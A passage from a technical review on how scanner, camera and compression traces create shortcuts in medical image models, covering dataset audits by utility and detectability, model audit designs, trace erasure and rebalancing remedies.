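A medical centre's label combines several influences, and Grisi and colleagues acknowledge that their margin cannot separate these influences. The distinction matters for forensic work because the scanner leaves an acquisition trace, whereas the stain changes the colour of the tissue itself, which even a perfect scanner would record.

The PLISM dataset contains matching images of the same slides scanned on several devices, which differ only in scanner, and of differently stained sections of the same tissue scanned on one device, which differ mainly in stain. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses these images to test whether an encoder can find the matching patch among 256 candidates, with separate scores for scanner and stain. The paper's fine-tuning also reduces the influence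 of the medical centre, raising the PathoROB index by 0.048 to 0.366 depending on the encoder. Because the index does not isolate the scanner's influence, it is unclear how much of the improvement concerns the scanner, and a low score is not evidence of a scanner trace.

### Identifying medical scanners from noise

Forensic researchers have adapted the sensor fingerprint to medical devices. Duan, Coatrieux and Shu (2014) showed in *Identification of digital radiography image source based on digital radiography pattern noise* that digital X-ray systems leave a noise pattern similar to a camera sensor's.

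CT is more difficult because a computer calculates each slice from X-ray measurements taken at many angles, so a gain error in one detector element affects many pixels. *CT-GAN* (2019), a paper on tampering with medical scans, warns that this makes CT noise very different from camera noise. *Computed Tomography Image Origin Identification Based on Original Sensor Pattern Noise* proposes identifying a scanner by the noise of its detectors and by the way its reconstruction program changes that noise. Scanners that use the same program would probably change the noise in the same way.

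In *CT-Scanner Identification Based on Sensor Noise Analysis* (2014), Kharboutly, Puech and colleagues averaged the noise residuals of 120 slices per scanner and matched other slices to these averages. For two Siemens scanners and one from General Electric, 95% to 97% of the matches were correct. But the General Electric scans showed a skull and the Siemens scans showed phantoms (artificial test objects), and outlines of these objects were visible in the averaged noise, so the matching may have relied partly on image content.

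In *Improving Sensor Noise Analysis for CT-Scanner Identification* (2015), the same group used phantoms on all three scanners and masked the edges before comparing the noise. Accuracy was 94.3% and 95.2% for the two Siemens scanners and 100% for the General Electric one, on 1,000 slices each. The group picked the reference slices at random from the same scans as the test slices, so both showed the same objects in nearly the same positions. Accuracy on real patients, whose anatomy varies, could be lower.

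These studies are meant to establish where a scan came from when its metadata is missing or unreliable. None covers MRI, and none uses the noise to check whether scanner and diagnosis are linked in a training set. Such a check would be most useful for collections that no longer record which scanner produced each image. It would first need testing on scans of different patients from many devices, including several of the same model.

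## Auditing a dataset: does the source predict the label, and can it be read from the image?

The X-ray networks could use the hospital as a shortcut because pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than at another and the hospital could be identified from the image. A developer can check a dataset for both conditions before training a model on it. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure for each. Utility is how much knowing an attribute, such as the camera, tells you about the label, and detectability is how well a network can predict that attribute from the image.

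The group, from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, later extended the method to medical text and tables. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues call this version G-AUDIT in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025). The paper has since appeared in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*, according to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026).

An attribute is a likely shortcut only if it has both properties. An audit of image sources could have five steps:

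1. Choose the level of source to examine, such as the device, the scanner model, the site or the processing pipeline.
2. Assign each image to a source, using metadata or, where that is missing, forensic evidence from the original file.
3. Measure utility from the sources and the labels alone.
4. Measure detectability on images of the size that the model will receive.
5. Rank the attributes by both measures and decide which ones need attention.

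Pavlak, Drenkow and their colleagues carried out steps 3 to 5 on attributes that were already recorded. Using forensic estimates to fill gaps in step 2 is mostly a proposal. Forensic researchers developed these estimates for criminal investigations, and neither Data AUDIT nor G-AUDIT uses them.

### Finding the source of each image

What an audit finds can depend on the level at which it defines a source. If it grouped only the Mount Sinai X-rays by hospital, it would find a single source and no utility. Dividing the portable X-rays by manufacturer would show that pneumonia was more common in images from one make of machine than the other. Subdividing a source can never lower its measured utility, but it leaves fewer images in each group, which makes the estimate less reliable. It therefore makes sense to start with sites or scanner models and subdivide them where there are enough images.

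Metadata is the easiest way to identify a source, but it is often missing. Of the roughly two billion captioned images in Re-LAION-2B, only about 40 million (2%) still had the Exif tags that Stojnić and colleagues needed. *EXIF as Language* (2023) found no usable tags in CASIA, one of its test collections, and only the width and height in another.

Hospitals store scans in the DICOM format, which has fields for the scanner and its settings. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (2026) warns that these fields are frequently missing, inconsistent or wrong. It describes MR-CLIP, a network trained to match MRI scans with descriptions of how they were acquired. As the researchers corrupted a larger share of the descriptions, the average match between scans and descriptions steadily worsened. A network like this could flag suspicious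 records for someone to check before an audit.

If the metadata is gone, the quantisation tables in a JPEG file may still point to the camera or editing program. After an upload, they may come from the website instead. *A Classification Engine for Image Ballistics of Social Data* (2016) uses them to study what each social network did to a picture. The website can be just as much of a shortcut as the camera, so the tables are still useful if the auditor records the source as a website and not as a camera.

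The pixels also provide evidence, including resampling patterns and the output of networks that identify camera models. The network in *EXIF as Language* was trained on pictures with Exif tags but does not need the tags to analyse new ones.

Grouping images by sensor noise can separate individual devices, although the method of Baar and colleagues split some cameras' pictures between groups and left some single images unmatched. The correlation between two images' noise residuals is often similar whether or not the images came from the same camera. Phan, Boato and De Natale (2018), in *Accurate and Scalable Image Clustering Based On Sparse Representation of Camera Fingerprint*, therefore reconstruct each residual from a small number of others and group the pictures that contribute most to each other's reconstruction. They process large collections in parts, which makes the method practical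 for more images, and they report that it also tolerates double JPEG compression.

The table separates evidence that researchers have already used to audit datasets from evidence that is so far only a candidate. The text below describes the header audit in the second row.

| Evidence | Source it can indicate | Use in dataset audits |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded metadata | Site, camera model or settings | Used by Pavlak and colleagues, Drenkow and colleagues and Stojnić and colleagues |
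| File header, including dimensions and quantisation tables | Camera model, program or website | Used to predict labels in brain MRI; Stojnić and colleagues measured the link between JPEG settings and class |
| Resampling patterns | Resizing step | Proposed |
| Camera-model networks | Camera model | Proposed |
| Grouping by sensor noise | One device | Proposed |

The auditor should estimate each image's source from the original file, where the traces are strongest, then test whether a network can still predict that source after the image is resized to 224 × 224 pixels. Testing on the full-size images would be circular, because if one network assigned the sources from those images, another can predict them from the same images. Even after resizing, the estimated source may partly reflect the subject of the picture if the forensic method responds to the scene.

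### Measuring utility

Pavlak and colleagues measure utility as mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about the label Y from learning the attribute A:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If a share p of the images is positive, then:

H = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is 1 bit when half the images are positive and 0 when all have the same label. H(Y | A) is the average uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known.

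Suppose two cameras took 500 images each, with 400 positives from the first and 100 from the second. Half of all the images are positive, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Within each camera's set, 80% of the images share a label, so knowing the camera leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty about the label. The utility is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits.

The proportions are the same as for the two imaginary clinics, so Cramér's V is again 0.6, and a model that predicts the label from the camera alone is again right 80% of the time. On data with the proportions reversed, the same model would be right only 20% of the time.

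Accuracy can miss a link between camera and label when the condition is rare. If 10% of one camera's images and 1% of another's are positive, the best guess is "negative" for both, so knowing the camera does not improve accuracy. With equal numbers of images from each camera, the utility is still 0.03 bits, out of 0.31 bits of total uncertainty about the label. A model could raise its AUC by giving higher scores to all the images from the first camera.

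Chance can also create apparent utility, especially when there are many small sources. If 1,000 images with a balanced label fall into 100 groups of ten, the formula gives about 0.07 bits even if the groups have nothing to do with the label. If every image forms its own group, the formula gives a full bit, which is meaningless. This would be a real danger when grouping images by sensor noise, which tends to split images from one camera into several groups and leave some images on their own. Both Data AUDIT and G-AUDIT adjust for chance and for the entropy of the attribute and the label, which makes it easier to compare attributes with different numbers of categories.

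Errors in the source labels can instead lower the measured utility. If a forensic method assigned a random 5% of the images in the two-camera example to the wrong camera, it would fall from 0.278 to 0.222 bits.

Measuring one attribute at a time can miss combinations that predict the label. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), an audit of public brain-tumour MRI datasets, therefore trains a set of decision trees to predict the diagnosis from each file's pixel dimensions, aspect ratio, file size, bytes per pixel, colour mode and quantisation tables. It scores the predictions by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each diagnosis. A score above chance shows that the origin of the files is linked to the diagnosis, but an image network may be unable to use this link because it receives only resized pixels.

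This score can underestimate the non-anatomical signal available from the source, although the paper calls it an upper bound. Two scanners can produce files with identical headers and still leave different noise in the pixels. The score can also overestimate that signal, because a JPEG's size depends partly on how much detail the picture contains. A tumour could change the file size without any difference between scanners.

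### Measuring detectability

To measure detectability, Pavlak and colleagues typically divide the dataset into three parts. They train a network on two parts to predict the attribute, apply it to the third, and repeat this until every image has a prediction Â from a network that was not trained on it. They then calculate how much information the prediction shares with the true attribute among images with the same label:

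CMI(Â; A | Y) = H(Â | Y) − H(Â | A, Y)

This is called conditional mutual information. Conditioning on the label matters because a network can often predict the camera from the disease. In the two-camera example, a network that detects the disease perfectly but cannot detect any camera trace could predict "first camera" for every positive image and "second camera" for every negative one. It would be right 80% of the time, and the mutual information between its predictions and the true camera would be 0.278 bits. But its prediction never varies among images with the same label, so the conditional mutual information is zero.

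Now suppose a network does recognise the cameras and identifies 95% of each camera's images correctly, whatever their label. Of the 500 positive images, it assigns 385 to the first camera and 115 to the second. The entropy of these answers is 0.778 bits, of which 0.286 comes from the network's errors, so the answers and the true camera share 0.49 bits of information. The negative images give the same result with the cameras reversed. Even a perfect network could achieve only 0.72 bits, which is the uncertainty about the camera that remains once the label is known.

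*Data AUDIT* tested whether conditioning is necessary by using an imaginary artefact. It randomly labelled some images in HAM10000, a collection of skin images, as having the artefact, without changing any pixels. These labels were made to correlate with the diagnosis to different degrees. When the correlation was strong enough, networks predicted the artefact much better than chance, even though it was not in the images. After conditioning on the diagnosis, every confidence interval for the artefact's detectability included zero.

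A permutation test checks whether chance could explain the result. It swaps attribute values between images with similar labels, which removes any link between the attribute and the image but keeps the link with the label. With the two cameras, this means shuffling the camera names among the positive images and, separately, among the negative ones. Repeating the shuffle many times gives the range of values expected by chance. For 1,000 images and two cameras, these values would average about 0.001 bits, so 0.49 would be overwhelming evidence of a visible difference. Pavlak and colleagues count an attribute as detectable if its value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones. About one in 20 undetectable attributes will pass this test by chance, so an auditor who tests dozens of attributes needs a stricter limit.

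The test could detect faint traces. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 gave an AUC of 0.71 and a detectability of only 0.05 (the maximum is 1), but this was still higher than all the shuffled values. At a standard deviation of 0.001, the AUC fell to 0.53 and the test no longer detected the noise.

Such checks on data without a real signal matter because a shortcut detector can easily report a shortcut where none exists. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit that searches for shortcuts in the representations of medical image models rather than in datasets, reports that three of its methods gave a false alarm every time at all the representation sizes tested. Two others did so with larger representations.

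### When conditioning on the label misleads

Conditioning on the label is appropriate when the label describes something that shapes the image, such as a tumour present before the scan. Conditioning can mislead when the label results from both the source and what the image shows.

Suppose a specialist clinic refers all its patients for treatment, while a general clinic refers only those with large lesions. Each clinic has 500 patients, half of them with large lesions, and the images contain no trace of the clinic. A network is trained to predict referral, which depends on both clinic and lesion size. Among the 750 referred patients, everyone with a small lesion comes from the specialist clinic. Lesion size and clinic therefore share about 0.25 bits of information in this group, although they are unrelated among all 1,000 patients. An auditor who conditioned on referral would wrongly conclude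 that the images contain a trace of the clinic.

Statisticians call a variable with two such causes a collider. Drenkow and colleagues advise against conditioning in these cases and instead measure the information between the attribute and its prediction across the whole dataset. For medical text, where the direction of cause and effect was ambiguous, they calculated detectability with and without conditioning and found fairly small differences. An auditor who is unsure of the causal direction in an image dataset can also calculate both.

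Conditioning also fails when each source has its own label, as in many of the early COVID-19 datasets. The label then determines the source, so the detectability is zero even if a network can recognise the source perfectly. Pavlak and colleagues saw a milder form of this effect, in which measured detectability fell as utility rose. Utility close to its maximum is therefore concerning whatever the detectability.

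G-AUDIT conditions on the label slightly differently. It trains a separate attribute network for each label, so that no network can use differences between healthy and sick patients. Drenkow and colleagues then describe combining all the predictions and calculating the information across labels, which can allow the label to affect the result again. In the two-camera example, a network for positive images that always predicts "first camera" and one for negative images that always predicts "second camera" would together score 0.278 bits without detecting anything in the images. Calculating the information within each label as well would be safer.

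### What a high or low detectability can mean

Measured detectability depends on the image size and the network. G-AUDIT shrinks every skin image to 224 × 224 pixels, the size its diagnostic networks receive, before measuring detectability. Testing full-size images could reveal a sensor fingerprint that is absent from the model's input, while images smaller than that input could lack a trace that the model can use.

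A low value means only that one network did not find the trace. Drenkow and colleagues audited a table of intensive care records with six types of model and found that some attributes were easier for one type to predict than for another. They suggest using a small group of models of different complexity. For images, this group should include the type of network the developer intends to train.

A high value does not show that the network recognised the source from a camera or processing trace. Networks can tell which of several large web datasets an image came from, and *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) attributes this ability to low-level traces of resolution rather than to subject matter. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) comes closer to the opposite conclusion. Its network identified which of three datasets an image came from with 82.0% accuracy, and with 77.4%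 accuracy after the researchers passed the images through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which should weaken compression traces.

The autoencoder test is inconclusive, because a rebuilt picture may still be as blurred or sharp as the original. Image traces are a less likely explanation for another result from the same study, in which the researchers replaced each picture with a map showing only the type of object at every pixel. A network still identified the dataset with 69.8% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Subject matter alone therefore reveals a lot about the source, and resolution probably adds to it.

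Comparing images with the same label controls only for the differences in subject matter that the label describes. If two clinics photograph different parts of the body, a network may recognise the clinic from the body part even among patients with the same diagnosis. The body part can also become a shortcut for predicting the diagnosis, and recompressing the images would not remove it.

### Planted artefacts and real skin images

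To test whether their measures predict actual harm, Pavlak and colleagues added artefacts to the skin images. They used 7,387 images from HAM10000, after removing repeated images of the same lesion, and trained networks to distinguish malignant from benign lesions. In one experiment, they compressed 1,000 images at JPEG quality 30 and made the compression increasingly common among malignant lesions. They then tested the networks on a worst case in which every benign image had the artefact and no malignant image did. As the utility of the artefact rose, the networks' performance fell below chance.

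In a larger experiment, the permutation test detected the artefact in 32 of 36 combinations of artefact and link strength. The four misses all involved JPEG compression at quality 90, which barely affected the diagnostic networks, changing their AUC by an average of 0.0003. This does not show that quality 90 is always harmless, because the detectors of generated images that Grommelt and colleagues examined did respond to it.

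Across the planted artefacts, higher utility went with a larger worst-case loss of AUC. Among artefacts with the same utility, the more detectable ones usually went with larger losses, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.80. This supports using both measures. The evidence is stronger than an audit of real attributes could provide, because the researchers controlled the artefacts and could compare the same images with and without them.

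They then audited the real attributes of HAM10000, all of which were detectable. Leaving out age, sex and lesion location, which are medically relevant, they ranked the data source as the greatest concern, followed by skin colour, rulers and ink markings. ICT&health gives an example of how the source can come to predict the label. One clinic mainly treated patients at high risk of skin cancer, while another was a general dermatology practice. The clinics used different cameras, and one regularly placed rulers next to lesions.

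G-AUDIT examined a larger collection, ISIC 2019, with 25,331 training images. Drenkow and colleagues excluded images with missing attributes. The table gives their adjusted values and the attribute network's F1 score, averaged over each attribute's categories.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 | 0.952 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 | 0.918 |
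| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 | 0.510 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 | 0.292 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 | 0.288 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 | 0.736 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 | 0.538 |

Year, height and width stand out on both measures. None of them causes cancer, and Drenkow and colleagues suggest they are proxies for the camera type or the clinic. All three probably reflect the same problem. Height and width were detectable even though every image had been shrunk and cropped to the same size, so the pixels still contained traces of the original dimensions or of something linked to them.

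The F1 scores alone would give a different ranking. Sex has a higher score than image width, but it has only two categories, so guessing does fairly well. Width has many categories, and a network that does badly on the rare ones can get a low average even if its predictions contain a lot of information about the image's origin. G-AUDIT combines predictions across labels, which could inflate detectability, but with utilities of only about 0.05, this can hardly explain values near 0.9.

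Even a utility of 0.05 can reflect a considerable difference in labels between sources. With two cameras and 500 images from each, it would correspond to about 315 positive images from one and 185 from the other. This comparison is approximate because the real attributes have more categories and the labels in ISIC 2019 are not balanced.

To estimate the possible damage, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark that a network could always detect. They varied how closely the mark followed the diagnosis in the training data, trained a network each time, and tested it on images where the relationship was completely reversed. When the mark followed the diagnosis as closely as year, height and width did, the AUC on the reversed images was about 0.2 lower than on test images where the original relationship held.

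This calculation gives an approximate worst case, because a clinic where the relationship is exactly reversed for every patient is unlikely to exist, and real traces may be harder to read than the artificial mark. However, it treats each attribute separately, so it could underestimate the effect of several attributes that together reveal more than any one of them.

### Deciding what to do with the ranking

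No threshold of utility or detectability makes a dataset unsafe. Drenkow and colleagues say that the values are hard to compare between datasets and that someone with medical knowledge still has to judge whether a high-ranking attribute is a legitimate sign of disease. Age, for example, can be both predictive and useful. An attribute with high utility and high detectability is a reason to test whether models trained on the data rely on it, or to collect more balanced data.

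Evidence from another kind of audit supports giving weight to utility. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* measured how diagnostic performance changed after information about patient characteristics was removed from the models' representations. Performance tended to change most when the removed characteristic was one of those with the highest odds ratio, another measure of association. In the two-camera example, the odds of a positive label are 4 to 1 for one camera and 1 to 4 for the other, so the odds ratio is 16.

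The direction of this relationship was the same for nine of ten findings, but its strength varied, and some characteristics mattered more than expected from their odds ratios. The study therefore recommends recalculating the ranking for each group of patients. It examined characteristics of hospital patients, not cameras, so it only indirectly supports ranking camera traces this way.

*Label leakage through file headers* (2026) examined six mammography datasets, one of them simulated, and proposes requiring datasets to pass checks of this kind before they are used for training. This "acceptance gate" is meant to stop developers from training models on data whose labels can be recovered from non-diagnostic information. The paper states that a pass does not certify a dataset's quality. A dataset can contain a shortcut and still pass if the shortcut depends on an attribute that nobody recorded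 or estimated.

The paper adds that a failed audit concerns a particular released copy of a dataset and its label file, and does not mean the dataset's creators were at fault. Another copy may have different headers, dimensions or compression, so an auditor has to repeat the audit whenever someone converts, resizes or merges the files. If only the label changes, for instance from malignancy to a specific diagnosis, the auditor can reuse the existing attribute predictions, as long as one network made them for all labels, and recalculate only the two measures.

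## Auditing a model: changing or removing the trace while the content stays the same

A dataset audit can show that a model could use a trace, but not that it does. Testing whether the model relies on the trace means changing it without changing the content. Most alterations affect both a little, so these tests need controls.

### Four versions of one picture

The cleanest design combines two kinds of content with two traces. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* comes close to this in a study of inpainting, in which a program replaces part of a photograph with generated content. Programs based on latent diffusion pass the whole photograph through an autoencoder, which weakens fine detail even in unedited areas. A detector could recognise this processing trace and ignore the generated part.

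To separate the two, the researchers copied the original pixels back into every area outside the edit. They also passed unedited photographs through the autoencoder. The table shows the share of pictures that Corvi and colleagues' detector classified as fake. The 0.5% is calculated from the detector's published precision and recall.

| Content | Autoencoder trace across the whole picture | No trace outside the edit |
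|---|---|---|
| Includes a generated region | 89% | 11% |
| Real content only | 91% | 0.5% |

Removing the trace lowered the share by 78 percentage points for edited pictures and by about 90 for real ones. Adding generated content raised the share by about 11 points when the trace was absent and did not raise it when the trace was present. The detector therefore relied almost entirely on the trace.

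The top row alone would be weaker evidence. The generated region keeps its own autoencoder trace, and half of the edits cover less than about 4% of the picture, so the detector might have had too little evidence. That can't be the whole explanation, because the pictures in the bottom row contain nothing generated and the detector still called 91% of them fake.

Detectors designed to avoid dataset biases also lost accuracy. After the exchange, DDA's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 58.4% and B-Free's from 97.4% to 81.1%. B-Free's accuracy was only 56% on pictures where the edit covered a fifth of the area or less. Across 16 systems, those that were best at detecting ordinary inpainting lost the most accuracy.

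Heavy compression changes both the trace and the content, so it cannot replace this design. If compression lowers a lung disease model's accuracy, the model may have relied on scanner noise, or the compression may have removed the fine texture of diseased lungs.

### Re-processing and paired photographs

An auditor who suspects that a model relies on compression traces can save every test image twice, once with the compression settings typical of the positive class and once with those typical of the negative class. Both copies are recompressed once, so recompression alone cannot explain a difference between their scores.

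The model has probably learned the shortcut if the positive settings raise the scores of both healthy and sick images. If the settings only destroy more detail, the scores will usually move towards the middle. Ricker and colleagues draw the same distinction for detectors of generated images.

The main confound is that altering an image can also remove evidence, so the most informative images are again those with no evidence to lose, like the uncompressed faces that Grommelt and colleagues used. Another control is to repeat the test on a model trained on balanced data. If the audited model responds much more strongly to the same altered images, damage to the images alone is unlikely to explain its response.

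Re-encoding cannot imitate a different lens or sensor. To test the effect of those, the auditor compares the model's scores on photographs of one scene taken with two cameras, or on scans of one tissue slide from two scanners. The auditor also needs repeated photographs from the same camera as a baseline, because Cidon and colleagues found that even two pictures taken a second apart could produce different answers. As with PairCams, the main confound is that pictures from different cameras also differ visibly. Matching brightness and colour before the comparison removes some of these differences. Paired X-rays are harder to obtain than paired slide scans, because X-raying a patient twice for an audit would expose them to unnecessary radiation.

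### New sources, and errors within each source

If the images cannot be altered or paired, the auditor can hold out all images from one source, train on the others, test on the held-out source, and repeat this for each source. The results should include the error rates for each combination of source and label, and the AUC within each source, because a trace shared by all images from a source cannot help rank them. A model that relies on a shortcut tends to produce false positives at sources that resemble those with many positive training images, and to miss positive cases at the others.

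Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, show that a model's measured performance can depend heavily on which test images contain the trace. They trained a network to detect drusen, deposits beneath the retina, in optical scans of the eye. To imitate acquisition noise, they applied a filter that removed a narrow band of spatial frequencies, and they linked it to the disease in 95% of the training images. The AUC was 0.99 on scans without the filter, so a hospital testing only on such scans would have missed the problem. It fell to 0.92 when half the scans had the filter regardless of disease, and to 0.74 when the link was reversed.

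Breaking down the errors by group can expose such a problem without a new test set. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on X-rays where the patient's sex matched the diagnosis in all but 50 of 10,000 cases. On a test set without this link, one network had an average accuracy of 66%, but only 26% in the worst of the four combinations of sex and diagnosis.

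A drop in performance at a new hospital doesn't show that the scanner is the cause, because the patients, disease severity and labelling may differ too. A good result is also inconclusive if the new hospital uses the same scanner model or software as the old ones. The training and test data should therefore be split by the suspected source, such as scanner model or processing pipeline, and forensic evidence could help to check that no scanner model or pipeline appears in both sets.

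### Same label, different source

A statistical test needs only each image's label, its source and the model's prediction. If the model uses only the content, and images with the same label have similar content at every source, its predictions for those images should not depend on the source. With two classes, the auditor can check this by applying the permutation test used in a dataset audit to the model's predictions of the label.

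Spisak (2021), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling*, extends this idea to labels and confounders that are continuous numbers. The partial confounder test has four steps:

1. Estimate how the confounder depends on the label.
2. Shuffle the confounder many times in ways that preserve this relationship.
3. Calculate R², the share of variance that the predictions and the confounder have in common, for the real data and for every shuffle.
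4. Take the proportion of shuffles with an R² at least as high as the real one as the p-value.

The test does not require retraining the model. In simulations with 1,000 cases, it detected a confounder that explained about 4% of the variance in the predictions at least 94% of the time. With 100 cases, the confounder had to explain about 12% of the variance for the test to detect it 75% to 98% of the time. A simpler alternative, partial rank correlation, produced too many false alarms when the data departed even slightly from a bell curve or a straight-line relationship.

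Spisak applied the test to a model that predicted autism from patterns of brain activity measured at several imaging centres. The centre explained 1.9% of the variance in the diagnosis but 16.9% of the variance in the predictions, and the test found that the predictions clearly depended on the centre. Two standard corrections reduced the 16.9% to 4.2% and 5.0%. Some dependence probably remained, since the p-values were still 0.04 and 0.009, although Spisak describes both corrections as effective against the centre's influence.

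The test also showed that one correction made the model worse. Head movement during the scan explained 11.1% of the variance in the original predictions. After Spisak used regression to remove movement from the input data, movement explained 35.9%, and more movement now went with a lower predicted probability of autism instead of a higher one. The predictions explained only 2.0% of the variance in the diagnosis, down from 12.6%.

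The main confound is that images with the same label can differ in content between sources. For instance, one hospital's pneumonia patients may be sicker than another's. Comparing patients of similar severity reduces this problem. As with detectability in a dataset audit, the test cannot work when each source has only one label.

### Erasing the trace

Another approach is to remove the trace from the test images and see whether the model's predictions change. The auditor first trains a new classifier on the images with the trace removed, to check that it can no longer identify the source. The auditor also alters a second set of images by a similar amount but leaves the trace intact. If the predictions change only when the trace is removed, damage to the content is a less likely explanation.

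Erasing a camera's trace without damaging the picture is difficult. Chen, Xiong and colleagues attempted it in *Camera Trace Erasing* (2020) to expose weaknesses in forensic methods. They trained a network on groups of patches from different cameras, with three aims. A network that recognises cameras should respond similarly to all the cleaned patches, and each patch should stay close to its original. Adding the part removed from one camera's picture to a cleaned picture from another should also make a classifier identify the first camera.

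The table shows how often an existing classifier still identified the camera among ten types, and how much each treatment changed the average pixel value. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Treatment | Camera identified | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 0 |
| JPEG compression at quality 30 | 56.3% | 3.6 |
| Stronger of two median filters | 21.3% | 3.8 |
| More effective of two denoising networks | 44.4% | 2.7 |
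| Trained eraser | 20.4% | 2.0 |

Compression at quality 30 changed the pictures almost twice as much as the eraser did, yet the classifier still identified the camera more than half the time. Heavy compression can damage the content and leave much of the trace, which is another reason not to use it to test whether a model relies on the trace. The median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its surroundings, removed more of the trace but leaves a streaky pattern of its own, and a model may respond to that.

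Even with the eraser, the classifier was right twice as often as guessing, and a second classifier was right 28.1% of the time. These classifiers had learned from unaltered pictures, so one trained on erased pictures might do better. The third training aim suggests a stronger audit. An auditor could add one camera's trace to another camera's cleaned picture and compare all four combinations of content and trace, although Chen and colleagues did not use the method this way.

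### Can a heat map locate the shortcut?

Attribution methods produce heat maps of the areas that influenced a prediction. Looking at the maps one by one reveals little about a trace that people can't see, so Achara and colleagues developed OSCAR, published in December 2025, to compare the maps across a whole dataset. OSCAR uses three models: the one under audit, a reference model trained for the same task on balanced data, and a model trained to predict the suspected attribute.

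OSCAR divides every image into blocks and ranks the blocks by their average heat. The median rank of each block over all test images gives one list of ranks per model: R_audit, R_ref and R_attr. OSCAR then uses linear regression to subtract the part of R_audit and R_attr that R_ref can predict. The correlation between the remainders e is:

ρ = corr(e_audit, e_attr)

A high ρ means the audited model and the attribute model emphasise the same areas for reasons the task does not explain. With ResNet50, ρ was about 0.96 when hair colour was linked to gender in face photographs, and about 0.91 when fluid around the lungs was linked to sex in chest X-rays. As Achara and colleagues added more counterexamples to the training data, ρ fell below zero for the faces and towards zero for the X-rays.

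Their experiments again show that a successful probe does not prove reliance. A linear probe predicted the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.924 for the ResNet50 trained on the strongly biased X-rays, and 0.909 for the reference model, which did much better in its worst group. With InceptionV3 the gap was larger (0.877 against 0.758), so probe results sometimes reflect reliance. Müller and Berens found a similar mismatch in the eye scans. Balancing the training data raised the AUC on the reversed test from 0.74 to 0.90, but a nearest-neighbour classifier could still detect the filter 80% of the time from the part of the representation used for diagnosis, compared with 84% before.

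OSCAR is poorly suited to a trace that covers the whole image evenly. If a model uses compression equally in every block, the trace does not change the blocks' ranking. OSCAR also scales each heat map to the same total, which removes any difference in overall strength. The sex-related signal in the X-rays was spread out, but breast tissue, which is in a similar position in many patients, may account for part of it. Achara and colleagues did not test a camera or compression trace.

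Some acquisition traces vary across the frame. Lens distortion, for example, grows towards the corners, so OSCAR might detect a model's reliance on it if the images are aligned. Sensor noise and compression depend more on local brightness and texture, which vary in position between photographs. For these traces, swapping fine and coarse detail between matched images, as Cozzolino and colleagues did with generated pictures, would probably be more informative than a map of positions.

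The maps' low resolution may also make the statistical evidence look stronger than it is. For a standard 224-pixel input, ResNet50's last layer produces a map of only 7 × 7 cells, which the software enlarges before OSCAR divides it into up to 784 blocks. Neighbouring blocks are therefore not independent, but OSCAR's permutation test shuffles them as if they were.

Achara and colleagues used the maps to reduce the influence of suspicious areas at test time. For the ResNet50 trained on faces, accuracy in the worst group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. For X-rays, it rose only from 25.9% to 30.3% with ResNet50 and fell from 34.6% to 33.4% with InceptionV3.

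### Balancing and re-encoding the training data

The most direct remedy is to collect images so that every source contributes similar proportions of each class. If that is impossible, developers can repeat the rare combinations of source and class during training. Müller and Berens compared this rebalancing with methods that change the model. Several of these split the representation into one part for the disease and one for the confounder, and penalise statistical dependence between the two.

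The table gives the AUC on ordinary test images and on images where the link between the confounder and the disease was reversed. The confounder was the patient's sex in the X-rays and the artificial filter in the eye scans.

| Method | X-rays, ordinary | X-rays, reversed | Eye scans, ordinary | Eye scans, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
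| Adversarial classifier | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

Rebalancing accounted for nearly all of the improvement on the X-rays. Distance correlation, a measure of dependence that includes nonlinear relationships, added little there but helped considerably with the filter. Penalising mutual information worked equally well on the X-rays, but training took 52 minutes, compared with three for distance correlation with rebalancing. Maximum mean discrepancy made the network worse on ordinary X-rays.

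On the eye scans, most methods made little difference when the link between the filter and drusen was moderate. Clear gains appeared only when about 90% or more of the images with the filter showed drusen. Rebalancing needs at least some examples of every combination, so it could not have repaired many of the early COVID-19 datasets. Müller and Berens also warn that removing one shortcut may lead a model to rely on another.

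Re-encoding all images in the same way leaves differences from earlier processing, so the detectors in the inpainting study could still recognise the autoencoder. Training on randomly compressed images may work better, because the network that Stojnić and colleagues trained this way retained almost no information about the JPEG setting.

### Augmentation and the adversarial linear layer

Augmentation applies random changes to the images during training. Stojnić and colleagues found that adding blur to a ResNet50's usual augmentations made it less sensitive to processing traces but hardly affected its sensitivity to camera traces. A combination of colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur reduced sensitivity to both.

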